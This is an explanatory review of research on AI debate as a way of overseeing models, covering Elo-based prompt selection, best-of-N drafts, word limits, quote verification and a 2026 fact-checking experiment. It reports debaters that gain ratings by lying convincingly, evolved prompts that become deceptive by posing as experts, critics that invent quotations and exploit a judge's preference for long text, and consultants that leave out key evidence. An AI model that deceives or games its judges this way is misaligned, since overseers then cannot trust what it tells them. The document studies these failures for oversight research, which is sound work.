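A program searches for the ratings whose predictions best fit all the matches. Two debaters with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a debater with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time.

Extending the invented example shows how this changes the choice of prompt. Suppose prompt P produces the debaters who concede 10% of the time when they have the wrong answer, and prompt Q produces debaters who never concede but are otherwise identical. When each debates a copy of itself, the judge scores 73% with P and 70% with Q, so P is better by judge accuracy. When P debates Q, P wins 70% of the time with the correct answer and 27% (0.9 × 30%) with the wrong one. Its average is 48.5%, which puts it about 10 Elo points behind Q.

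Researchers can also calculate Elo without knowing the correct answers, which they would have to do when supervising a system that knows more than they do. But a high rating only means that a debater is good at persuading a particular judge. GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so without a word limit a prompt could gain Elo just by producing more text. A debater can also raise its rating by lying convincingly. Choosing prompts by Elo removes the reward for conceding, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will become more accurate.

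Khan and colleagues tested whether better debaters make the judge more accurate. They rated 20 debaters, each a model combined with some method of improving its arguments, in a tournament on 291 questions. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge was right more often when the debaters had higher ratings. The researchers also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing the correct answer and the wrong one. Debaters did better with the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. Some of the advantage may come from concessions, which lower a debater's rating on the wrong side.

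### What best-of-N added

The choice of model affected the ratings most. To vary persuasiveness within a model, the researchers used best-of-N, in which the debater writes N drafts of an argument. A scoring model that hasn't read the story evaluates each draft alongside a dummy reply in which the opponent simply insists on being right. The debater submits the draft that makes the scoring model most confident in the debater's side. In one example from the paper, a draft scored 99.98% and another for the same answer scored about 95%, so the first went to the judge.

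The scoring model was usually GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the main judge, so some of the improvement may have come from choosing arguments that this particular judge tended to favor. In one match between two copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, one used a draft chosen from 16 and the other wrote only one. The copy with 16 drafts won 77% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 73% with Claude 2.1 and 64% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of the benefit therefore carried over to judges that were not used to choose the drafts. The win rate may also have been lower with GPT-3.5-Turbo because weaker judges have more difficulty telling arguments apart.

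Ratings stopped improving at about 16 drafts. As the number of drafts increased, judges became more accurate after debates and less accurate after consultancies, because selection helped consultants most when they had the wrong answer. The main results use best-of-16 for both debaters and consultants, so debate's 22-point lead is partly a product of the selection.

The researchers also tested debaters with lower ratings and found them less useful to people. Human judges were less accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters than in any of the trials with GPT-4 models. But the results for those two were very similar, even though model judges had rated them 139 Elo points apart. Ratings from model judges seem to be only a rough guide to what persuades people.

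### A replication with single drafts

*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a post by Fleming on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a test of the method without best-of-N. Fleming ran the original researchers' published code, and so presumably their prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and one draft per argument. The test covered 40 questions and cost about $60.

| Condition | Correct verdicts out of 40 | Accuracy |
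|---|---|---|
| Naive judge | 16 | 40% |
| Consultant with the wrong answer | 13 | 32.5% |
| Consultant with the correct answer | 39 | 97.5% |
| Debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| Interactive debate | 30 | 75% |
| Full-access judge | 34 | 85% |

The judge was right in 52 of 80 consultancies, an average accuracy of 65%, which the post miscalculates as 57.5%. Debate's lead over consultancy is therefore 17.5 percentage points, not 25.

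Debate clearly helped, even without selection among drafts, but there were too few questions for finer comparisons. Debate led to 33 correct verdicts out of 40 (82.5%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 91%. That interval is too wide to show that debate works better without best-of-N, although 82.5% is higher than the original 76%. It is also too wide to show that debate is nearly as good as reading the story, although those two conditions differ by only one verdict.

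Fleming had planned to use a version of Llama without any fine-tuning, but technical problems prevented this. That experiment would have been more informative, because it could have shown how much the result depends on using debaters that developers have trained to be honest.

### Evolving the prompts automatically

Khan and colleagues rewrote their prompts by hand, whereas *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* used a program. The researchers started with 35 short strategies in seven families, such as rational argument, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and deception. Examples include "You use logical deduction to win debates" and "You're god". Debaters using these strategies competed for Elo ratings. The program then discarded the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model wrote replacements based on the ones that remained. The process ran for 20 generations,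 with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes as debaters and judges.

In one run with the smallest model, strategies with higher ratings also led to higher judge accuracy on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. This agrees with the 2024 result but is fairly weak support for it. The run used only ten test questions, and the correlation includes a control family of deliberately inept strategies, in which the program kept the worst performers. Including very bad strategies can produce a high correlation even if the good ones barely differ from one another.

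The study also compares tuning for wins with tuning for accuracy. In tuning for accuracy, strategies worked in pairs and earned ratings when the judge reached the correct answer. The researchers measured how much accuracy fell between the questions used for tuning and new ones. Accuracy fell less with tuning for wins in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of tuning questions. The largest difference, 13.9 points, came from the smallest model with three tuning questions. With 100 questions, the differences were about three points or less, and one of the three models did better when tuned for accuracy.

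So tuning for wins may also reduce overfitting, mainly when there are very few questions. But the objective wasn't the only difference between the two versions. In the accuracy version, the researchers also asked the model that wrote new strategies to make the debaters more truth-seeking, which comes close to inviting a debater with the wrong answer to concede. The paper doesn't report how many debaters conceded, so it is unclear how many of the accuracy-tuned pairs succeeded for that reason.

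In one run of tuning prompts for wins, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. By the end, the deceptive prompts in the paper's examples had become long instructions to pose as a leading expert and claim overwhelming support from other experts. The judge's prompt had no rule about verified quotes, so it gave the judge no particular reason to discount such claims. The researchers conclude that persuasion should not be the only objective, because it can reward deception.

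### Arguing against a belief

A debater who never openly concedes might still argue less well for an answer it takes to be false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect in o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers collected 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion and asked each model for its view several times, in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions that all four models answered consistently and treated the answers as the models' beliefs. The models then argued both sides before a less capable judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, under instructions not to concede and to make winning their primary objective.

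All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it found those against the model's own view clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

Carro and colleagues take the Elo result as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's opinions may be a simpler explanation. Some of the dilemmas are quite one-sided, such as whether to search the internet for answers during an online exam. The judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models debated and which side each defended. If the judge and the debaters mostly shared the same views, a model defending its own belief would usually be defending the judge's too. That would also explain how arguments that looked better on their own could lose debates.

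These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether a debater's beliefs affect judge accuracy. The hidden-passage task is better suited to testing this. The judge trained by Arnesen and colleagues was more accurate when the debaters favored the correct answer, although those questions may also have been easier. Khan and colleagues caution that all their debaters had training that encourages honesty, and that debate might not work as well with models that are willing to deceive.

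## Word limits and number of rounds

Choosing prompts by Elo works only if the judge rewards better arguments and not just longer ones. Early on, Khan and colleagues found that debaters who revised their drafts after criticism from a second model won more often than those who didn't. But the revised arguments were often much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the criticism had helped or the judge just favored longer arguments.

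### Longer arguments and higher ratings

One tournament had six debaters, one for each combination of model (Claude 2.1 or GPT-4-Turbo) and requested argument length (100, 200 or 300 words). GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, which covered 291 questions. The debaters' ratings rose noticeably with the word count.

Khan and colleagues took this as evidence of verbosity bias, a preference for length regardless of quality, but the tournament alone doesn't prove it. A 300-word argument on the hidden-passage task has room for several more quotations than a 100-word one, and a sensible judge might prefer the side that shows more of the story. Whatever the reason, the researchers had to control length before they could compare prompts.

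Research on chatbots had already found a similar preference. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews studies in which GPT-4, as a judge, favored longer answers over shorter ones of comparable quality, and sometimes chose the longer answer even when it was wrong. One of these studies concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

Newer judges vary a lot in how much they prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of the same answers. On its scale, zero means no preference and a positive score means a preference for length. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, all five models tested preferred it at least 88% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used a different measure on MT-Bench,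 a set of chatbot questions, and found almost no length preference in any of 21 model judges. The paper warns against assuming that this holds for other tasks.

Neither audit involved debates, where a debater can learn to exploit the judge's preferences. That happened in the Google DeepMind study of debate training on mathematics problems, in which one player writes a solution and a critic attacks it. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's output grew substantially and it soon won on almost every problem, which the researchers attribute to the judge's preference for long text. They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to the excess, which kept the game balanced. But at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type for emphasis and occasionally dominated. The researchers acknowledge that a short critique may not have room to explain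 a subtle error.

### Enforcing a limit

An instruction in the prompt is not enough to control length. When Khan and colleagues asked for a particular number of words, the results usually centered on that number but varied widely, and Claude sometimes wrote 70 words too many. They therefore added a filter:

1. The prompt gives the debater a limit of 100 words and repeats it just before the model writes.
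2. The model writes three candidates for every draft it needs. With best-of-16, that makes 48 candidates per argument.
3. A program rejects any candidate with fewer than 70 or more than 150 words.
4. If fewer than 16 acceptable drafts remain, the program makes up the number with rejected ones, first truncating any that are too long. If the cut falls inside a quotation, the program closes the quotation so that the fragment can still go through verification.

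The scoring model then chooses among the 16 drafts as usual. One debater could still write twice as much as the other under this filter, but GPT-4-Turbo's arguments stayed close to 100 words, so this probably had little effect on the main results.

The researchers also had to cut the critic's feedback to two points and 150 words. When the critic gave a debater five suggestions, the debater tried to include all of them and went over its word limit.

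### What equal transcripts control for

Like Michael and colleagues in 2023, Khan and colleagues gave the consultant twice as many words as each debater, so that debate couldn't do better just because the judge read more. The consultant's prompt set a limit of 200 words, and the filter accepted 140 to 300. Over three rounds, both protocols can give the judge at most 900 words of argument:

debate: 2 debaters × 3 rounds × 150 words = 900

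consultancy: 1 consultant × 3 rounds × 300 words = 900

That total doesn't include any questions to the consultant. Because the totals are equal, a larger amount of text can't explain debate's advantage, but the judge still gets very different material in the two protocols.

| Maximum words arguing for | Debate | Consultant with the correct answer | Consultant with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
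| The correct answer | 450 | 900 | 0 |
| The wrong answer | 450 | 0 | 900 |

The correct answer gets an average of 450 words across the two kinds of consultancy, the same as in debate. But in half of the consultancies, nobody argues for the correct answer, and the judge has to draw out the missing evidence by asking questions. So even with equal word counts, comparing consultancy with debate can't show whether debate helps because the debaters answer each other or because the judge hears from both sides. The double consultancy devised by Arnesen and colleagues, which came within two points of debate, is a better control for distinguishing these explanations.

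Equal word counts don't guarantee equal amounts of evidence either, because a consultant can use up the words by repeating quotations, as the consultants trained by Arnesen and colleagues did.

### Short and long arguments with human judges

Khan and colleagues enforced no word limits in their first four trials with people. After the fourth, they surveyed their 21 judges, and 16 replied. Of these, 56% said longer debate arguments were easier to judge, and 38% saw no difference. Most (81%) said they relied mainly on quotes to decide, so longer arguments may have been easier to judge because they contained more quotes. Arguments that are easier to judge don't necessarily lead to more correct verdicts, though.

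The next trial compared short arguments of 80 to 110 words with long ones of 300 to 350. Over three rounds, a judge read about 500 to 650 words in a short debate and 1,800 to 2,100 in a long one. The median story was about 7,000 tokens long, or somewhat over 5,000 words, so a long debate was more than a third as long as a typical story.

Accuracy in this trial was in the same 86% to 92% range as in the other trials with GPT-4 models, which suggests that length doesn't strongly affect people's accuracy. Small differences between trials could come from easier or harder stories.

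The comparison within this trial is less confounded because the researchers rotated the same questions among the conditions, so different judges saw the same question with different argument lengths. But the trial was small, with 578 verdicts on 32 questions. If those verdicts were spread evenly over debates and consultancies of both lengths, there were about 145 for each combination. At around 89% accuracy, short and long debates would have to differ by roughly seven points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Verdicts on the same question tend to agree, so the true threshold is higher. These results make a large effect of length unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

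A week later, the researchers first compared debate and consultancy at matched lengths, giving consultants 300 words per argument and each debater 150. This trial had only 16 questions and 318 verdicts, but debate beat consultancy, as it did in every trial that included both. The final test on 47 questions used the same limits. These results are good evidence that debate's advantage with human judges does not come from longer transcripts.

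### Volume as a means of persuasion

More recent work suggests that length can matter a great deal to people when the other side can't match it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to change strangers' views on British policy issues in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly and changed people's views more.

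For a second study, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still moved opinions by 4.1 more points on a 100-point scale than the coached debaters did. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

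As in the 2024 debates, instructions alone did not control the length. Hackenburg and colleagues corrected the average instead, by giving each model a new target every day:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the desired average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the desired average is 51 words and the first 40% of conversations averaged 60. The new target is then (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. This method matches the average but allows individual messages to be much longer or shorter, whereas the 2024 filter checks every argument.

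The limits reduced the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether the people being persuaded thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

These experiments measured persuasion, not accuracy. The policy questions had no answer key, so a change of opinion couldn't be scored as right or wrong. There was also no opponent to challenge false claims, which makes the setting closer to consultancy than to debate. Length and speed changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, the results give a reason to limit length even when the judges are people, because a persuader who can produce three times as many claims has an advantage that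 doesn't depend on the claims being true. But a limit removes accurate claims along with false ones, and participants said they learned less from the restricted AI.

### More rounds

Adding rounds also gives the judge more text, and it lets the debaters answer each other more often. Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies of up to six rounds on 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo remained about equally accurate in longer debates, but weaker judges got worse, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly after the second round.

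The researchers suggest that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive over time, partly because the other debater chooses quotations poorly. But when they had GPT-4-Turbo score drafts during best-of-N selection, its confidence in the wrong side's drafts fell from round to round, while its confidence in the correct side's rose. However, GPT-4-Turbo compared each draft with a dummy reply, not with the opponent's real argument. It is also a strong model, whereas the clear decline was in the weak judges, who may simply have lost track of a longer exchange.

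Consultancy, by contrast, improved with more rounds. The judge model asked the consultant more questions and became less inclined to agree, whichever answer the consultant defended. That helps only if the judge loses more trust in wrong consultants than in right ones, because

consultancy accuracy = ½ × (share of correct consultants believed + share of wrong consultants disbelieved)

For example, a judge who believes 95% of correct consultants and 85% of wrong ones is right 55% of the time. If further questions reduce those figures to 90% and 70%, accuracy rises to 60%.

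The number of rounds affects how large debate's advantage looks. With model judges, a longer format would probably have narrowed the gap between debate and consultancy in Khan and colleagues' 2024 study. They chose three rounds because that was the fewest that allowed a reasonable exchange, with a criticism in the second round and a defense in the third. Three rounds also left room for two sets of questions from a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from 2026, also uses three rounds, and its debater prompt repeats much of the 2024 wording on word limits.

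The results from the experiment with model judges may not apply to people. In the survey, 44% of the human judges said more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of replies from the effect of length, since each extra round added up to 300 words. A cleaner test would keep the total at 900 words and divide it into one, two or three rounds. Another would remove the rebuttals without shortening the debate.

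An extra turn did help a weak judge in the Google DeepMind study. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, then let the player who wrote the solution answer the critic. With this rebuttal, the judge's verdicts stayed closer to the truth during training, and the solutions were more accurate. With the ordinary judge, the rebuttal made no difference in preliminary runs.

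This need not contradict the 2024 result for GPT-3.5-Turbo, because here the extra turn made it possible to answer the critic's bluffs. Against the weakened judge, the critic had learned to invent quotations and claim that the other player had misread the problem, and without a rebuttal nobody could answer those claims. In the 2024 debates, both sides had already been able to reply by the second round, so further rounds mostly gave a struggling judge more to read.

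## Rules for quoting the passage

Letting debaters reply is one defense against invented quotations. A program can also check each quotation against the story before the judge reads it. Michael and colleagues did this in 2023, Anthropic did it in its one-argument debates, and Khan and colleagues built a similar system. In Khan and colleagues' ordinary debates, the program's marks on quotations are the only information about the story that doesn't come from a debater.

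### How a program checks a quotation

The debater's prompt asks for tags around anything quoted from the story. Once the debater has written an argument, a program takes the text between each pair of tags and does the following:

1. It strips the punctuation from both the quotation and the story and puts them in lowercase.
2. It searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken string.
3. If it finds a match, it replaces the tags with ones that mean "verified". If not, the new tags mean "unverified".

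The program skips quotations without tags, such as words in ordinary quotation marks, and the judge's prompt says to treat them as unverified. Human judges saw colors instead of tags, with verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow.

The debaters also see the marks from the next round on, and their prompt encourages them to point out when an opponent hasn't quoted anything directly. With best-of-N, the program checks every draft before the scoring model reads it. The scoring model gets the same warnings about unverified quotes as the judge, so a draft with an invented quotation is less likely to be selected.

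This selection seems to work, since within each model family, debaters that used best-of-N or a critic had more verified quotes on average than those that used neither. GPT-4-Turbo's quotes were mostly genuine. Claude and GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more fake quotes, which Khan and colleagues defined as quotes of more than seven words that shared no phrases with the story. The Claude models quoted most often, but their quotes were short.

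The researchers think GPT-4-Turbo probably has high Elo ratings partly because it quotes accurately. That is plausible, but the judge was told to distrust unverified quotes, so the ratings partly measure how well a model follows the quoting rules.

### What a match establishes

Here is an invented passage:

> The captain stared at the cook. "Doran took the money?" "I saw him," said the cook. An hour later the cook admitted that he had hidden it himself.

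Two debaters argue about who took the money. The program would mark their quotations like this:

| Quotation | Mark | What is in the story |
|---|---|---|
| "Doran took the money." | Verified | The captain's question, which has lost its question mark |
| "I saw him" | Verified | A lie that the cook later takes back |
| "Doran stole the money" | Unverified | Nothing with this wording |
| "the cook … had hidden it himself" | Unverified | A fair abridgement, but not an unbroken string |
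| "the cook admitted that he had hidden it himself" | Verified | The sentence that settles the question |

Verification shows only that a quote's words occur in the story in that order, not who says them, whether the speaker is telling the truth, or what comes next. A debater with the wrong answer can therefore present two verified quotes. The debater with the right answer can also lose the verified mark on a quote by shortening a sentence.

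*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of legal research reports written by AI, separately checks whether a cited source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, including any conditions and exceptions, and whether the source supports the particular claim. In a debate, a string match confirms that the quoted words appear exactly in the passage, but the opponent and the judge must check whether the debater represents the passage faithfully and whether it supports the claim.

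One of the debates that Khan and colleagues reproduce went wrong for this reason. The debaters were asked what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, the narrator asks Paul what he is doing on Earth, and Paul says he is doing research for a company that sells meat. Paul asks the same question back, and the narrator says he is scouting for places where tourists can watch wars. The debater with the wrong answer quoted the narrator's reply and attributed it to Paul. The other debater objected and quoted Paul's reply in all three rounds, but never included the question before it.

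The judge wrote that it was hard to tell who had said what, and leaned toward the wrong answer because the quotation supporting it was highlighted as genuine. The other debater's quotation was also genuine. The program would have verified a sixteen-word quotation from the story running from the narrator's question into Paul's answer, which would have shown that the attribution was false.

### Quotes without arguments, and arguments without quotes

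Khan and colleagues also measured how quotes and arguments each affect the judge. GPT-4-Turbo served as judge, debater and consultant, with best-of-16 selection. In one version the debaters could only quote, in another they could only argue in their own words, and in the third they could do both, as in the main experiments.

In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate when shown only quotes and least accurate when shown only arguments. The paper describes accuracy with quotes alone as "much higher" than with quotes and arguments together. In the main results, with the same models and the same selection, the judge was 76% accurate in debates that included both quotes and arguments, and the judge with full access to the passage was 92.5% accurate. If the questions were similarly difficult, accuracy with quotes alone was probably between these two figures.

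Arguments alone did worst because, without quotes, a debater can claim that anything happened in the story, and the judge can't tell a true summary from an invented one. It is less clear why adding arguments to genuine quotes would make the judge less accurate.

The Teena debate suggests an explanation. Debater B accurately quoted Eddie's speech about radioactivity but added, in B's own words, the false claim that he gives it during the hike. Without that claim, the judge would have seen a speech about uranium from one side and lines about searching for it on a hike from the other, with nothing to connect the speech to the hike. Debater A would also have lost the explanation that the conversation took place at dinner, which was in A's own words. But the correct answer to a QuALITY question often has a line or two in the story that supports it directly, while the wrong answer usually needs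 someone to explain why a passage supports it.

Part of the gain may have come from the judge seeing more of the story. If the word limit stayed the same, debaters who could only quote could use all of it for evidence. Concessions may have reduced the gain by raising accuracy in the other two versions. They would have raised accuracy with quotes alone little or not at all, because debaters who can't write their own sentences can't admit to being wrong.

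Human judges in the 2022 single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues also did slightly better without the arguments, so the pattern isn't specific to GPT-4-Turbo.

More recent evidence shows that wording can sway people even when debaters are told to stick to the facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories they had not read. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither was allowed to make up facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to add professional jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an emphasis on whatever the judge had read first. They left the opening statements and the other side's speeches unchanged.

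On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. The longer speeches included an additional supporting reason, so that technique changed more than the style. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges, so the effect of ordinary rhetoric could be smaller. Their result shows that rhetoric can override evidence, but because it combines both sides, it doesn't show that rhetoric helps a debater with the wrong answer more than one with the right answer.

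Khan and colleagues kept the arguments even though this lowered accuracy, because quote-only debates would be unnatural to read and less like the way people use AI. They could therefore have achieved an accuracy higher than 76% with these models.

### Getting the judge to use the marks

Evidence from medicine suggests that even a capable judge may not notice when a quotation is invented. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) asked model judges to rate how verifiable the citations were in answers about rare diseases. The judges rated how well referenced the text looked, not whether the references were real. They could identify the unverifiable citations only in a second round, when the researchers gave each judge a report showing which of the cited papers existed in PubMed, a database of medical research.

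A judge may not use the tags that show whether a quote is verified. With the first judge prompts in the 2024 study, the model judge gave as much weight to unverified quotes as to verified ones. Khan and colleagues tested this by altering the tags in debates on 150 questions. They either removed the tags from one debater's quotes or changed "verified" to "unverified", in some versions for the debater with the correct answer and in the rest for the other debater. The words of the debate stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the tags.

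| Whose quotes lost their marks | Accuracy with the first prompt | Accuracy with the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The debater with the wrong answer | Hardly changed | High |
| The debater with the correct answer | Hardly changed | Low |

The stricter prompt explains what each tag means, warns that unverified quotes "should not be trusted", and repeats the warning just before the judge decides. It also instructs the judge to consider, before answering, whether the verified quotes make each debater's arguments trustworthy. The paper doesn't print the earlier prompt, but describes the changes as more explicit instructions about the quote system and extra advice for the judge's reasoning. The researchers tested these changes together, so it is unclear which one made the difference.

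*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) copies most of the stricter wording in its judge prompt for reading-comprehension debates, but replaces "story" with "article".

The test shows that the judge responded to the marks, but not how much the stricter prompt improved accuracy in ordinary debates. When both debaters are GPT-4-Turbo, most quotes on both sides are genuine, so the marks give the judge little reason to prefer either side. The stricter prompt should matter more when one debater makes up quotations. A prompt tested only on accurate debaters could seem to work but fail with dishonest ones.

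A judge that obeys the marks also depends on the marks being accurate. In half of the altered debates, the experimenters had removed the marks from genuine quotes by the debater with the correct answer. The judge followed its instructions and got more of these debates wrong. Without the story, it could not tell that the marks were wrong.

Newer models can rely too much on a checking tool even when they have the evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether model judges could tell if a cited document was still in force. The judges had the texts and a publisher's record of which documents had been replaced. When the record was correct, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries, the judges caught markedly fewer of those replacements than they had from the texts alone, and they usually did not mention the missing entries.

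A label warning that the record was unverified or incomplete reversed most of this loss for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms they had raised when working from the texts alone. The 2024 judge needed a firmer instruction to take the marks seriously, while these judges needed a warning that the record might be wrong, so a checking tool's description may need to either increase or reduce the judge's trust in it. A judge in a hidden-passage debate would benefit less from such a warning because it cannot read the text itself.

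### What went wrong when people chose the wrong answer

Faulty marks do not seem to have caused many mistakes in the final human trial. The human judges gave 161 wrong verdicts. For each one, Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant part of the story, then recorded what had contributed to the mistake. A verdict could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. These are the main ones, plus unverified quotes:

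| Contributing cause | Wrong verdicts after debate | Wrong verdicts after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| The side with the correct answer chose its quotes badly | 67% | 13% |
| The debater with the correct answer didn't respond adequately to the other | 26% | – |
| Quotes could not easily demonstrate the correct answer | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread something or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
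| The correct answer required large inferences from the story | 14% | 4% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from the consultant with the wrong answer | – | 74% |
| The side with the correct answer used unverified quotes | 0% | 3% |

In most debates that the judge got wrong, the debater with the correct answer failed to use a quotation from the story that clearly supported that answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims. Some debaters also wasted words by repeating a quotation. Human debaters had similar trouble in 2023. Poor quotes matter so much because most judges said in the survey that they relied mainly on quotes to decide.

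The 67% is less precise than it looks. The overall error rates imply only about 60 wrong verdicts after debates, so each 26% figure represents about 15 verdicts. The researchers also knew the correct answer when they looked for better quotations, which makes a decisive line much easier to recognize. They didn't rerun the debates with the better quotations to see whether the judges would change their verdicts.

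Still, the finding points to a weakness in best-of-N. The scoring model isn't given the story, so it can choose the most convincing of the 16 drafts but can't detect when all of them miss the best line. The critic in the other method was given the story, and its prompt gave the highest priority to suggesting better quotes. But revision with a critic raised a debater's rating less than best-of-N did for the same number of calls to the debater model. The critic also sometimes misquoted the story.

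Consultancies usually failed because the consultant left out evidence. In one example, the question was why nobody in a small town has heard of a man called Haron Gorka. He is a visitor from another star, but the consultant argued that he was using a false name. It quoted a postal worker and the police, who had never heard of him, and left out a line in which another character mentions centuries of travel from their home near the star Canopus. The judge asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, but the consultant kept returning to the townspeople. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. Checking the consultant's quotations couldn't have prevented this, because the problem was the line it left out.

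### Evidence that nobody can quote

Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a consistent version of the story that supports it, and a judge who hasn't read the story could not tell that it was invented. The judges' low accuracy when they saw arguments alone supports this concern. Debaters without training in honesty might have lowered accuracy further.

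The researchers expect useful forms of debate to need some equivalent of the quote check. Debaters could quote trusted sources or data, a debate about physics could draw on experimental results, and one about mathematics might need simulators. The researchers leave open whether the method would work when the evidence is much longer than a story of about 8,000 tokens, such as the published literature on a scientific question. A capable model may also know things from training that it can't trace to any source, so it could be right and have no evidence to show the judge.

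Even with a complete text, some true claims are hard to support with a quotation. In another of the sample consultancies, the question is how an organization called the CPA prevents crime. The wrong answer was brain implants, and the consultant, who had the correct answer, said that the story never mentions them. The model questioning the consultant asked twice for a quotation that would rule implants out. No such quotation exists unless someone in the story says that the CPA doesn't use them. The consultant could only list the methods that the story does mention and argue that it would have mentioned implants too if the CPA used them.

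The human judge who read this exchange chose correctly with 95% confidence, so the missing proof did no harm here. But a dishonest consultant can claim just as easily that the story never mentions something, and the quotation checker can't test that claim. Searching the story for the word "implant" would have helped, but the judge couldn't request a search. A 2026 experiment let judges query a fact checker.

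## Giving the judge a few fact checks: a 2026 experiment on invented worlds

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a report posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, found that judges who could check a few claims were fooled more often than judges who could check none, although checking should make a judge harder to fool. The researchers who followed up on the report found that bugs had caused roughly half of the effect. The effect nearly vanished when they repeated the experiment with much stronger judges.

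### Three continents that nobody could look up

The author had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their politics, history and unresolved problems. No judge could have seen these worlds in training, which is an advantage over QuALITY. The author then generated 106 questions that required combining several facts. Each came with a correct answer, a plausible wrong answer and a suggested line of argument for the wrong one.

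Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, read the description and debated each question three times, which produced 318 transcripts. Each debater made three statements. One judge was a third copy of the same model, so its only disadvantage was having less information than the debaters. The other judge was Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model that was also less capable than the debaters.

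After reading the transcript, the judge could query another copy of the 70B model, called the oracle, which had the description. The judge was told to ask whether the description supported a particular assertion. The oracle was supposed to answer "yes" if the description supported the assertion, "no" if it contradicted the assertion and "not addressed" if it did neither. The debaters could not respond to the oracle's answers.

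The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge | Debates per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% | 318 |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% | 318 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% | 318 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% | 318 |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested | 39 |

The 8B judge has no result for 20 queries because long exchanges with the oracle overran the amount of text it could process.

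### Which differences are larger than chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a rate p measured on n independent cases:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the 70B judge, the standard error is 0.8 points with no queries and 1.6 points with one. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8² + 1.6²), or about 1.8 points. A difference of more than 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points, is unlikely to be due to chance.

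But the 318 debates aren't independent, because each question was used in three debates. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were separate questions. In the worst case, all three debates on a question get the same verdict, so there are effectively only 106 observations and the margins of error grow by a factor of √3.

| Judge and queries | Rise over no queries | Margin with 318 independent debates | Margin with 106 |
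|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, 1 query | 6.9 points | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 70B, 2 queries | 7.5 points | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 70B, 5 queries | 3.4 points | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 8B, 1 query | 2.8 points | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| 8B, 2 queries | 7.5 points | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| 8B, 5 queries | 4.4 points | 6.3 | 10.9 |

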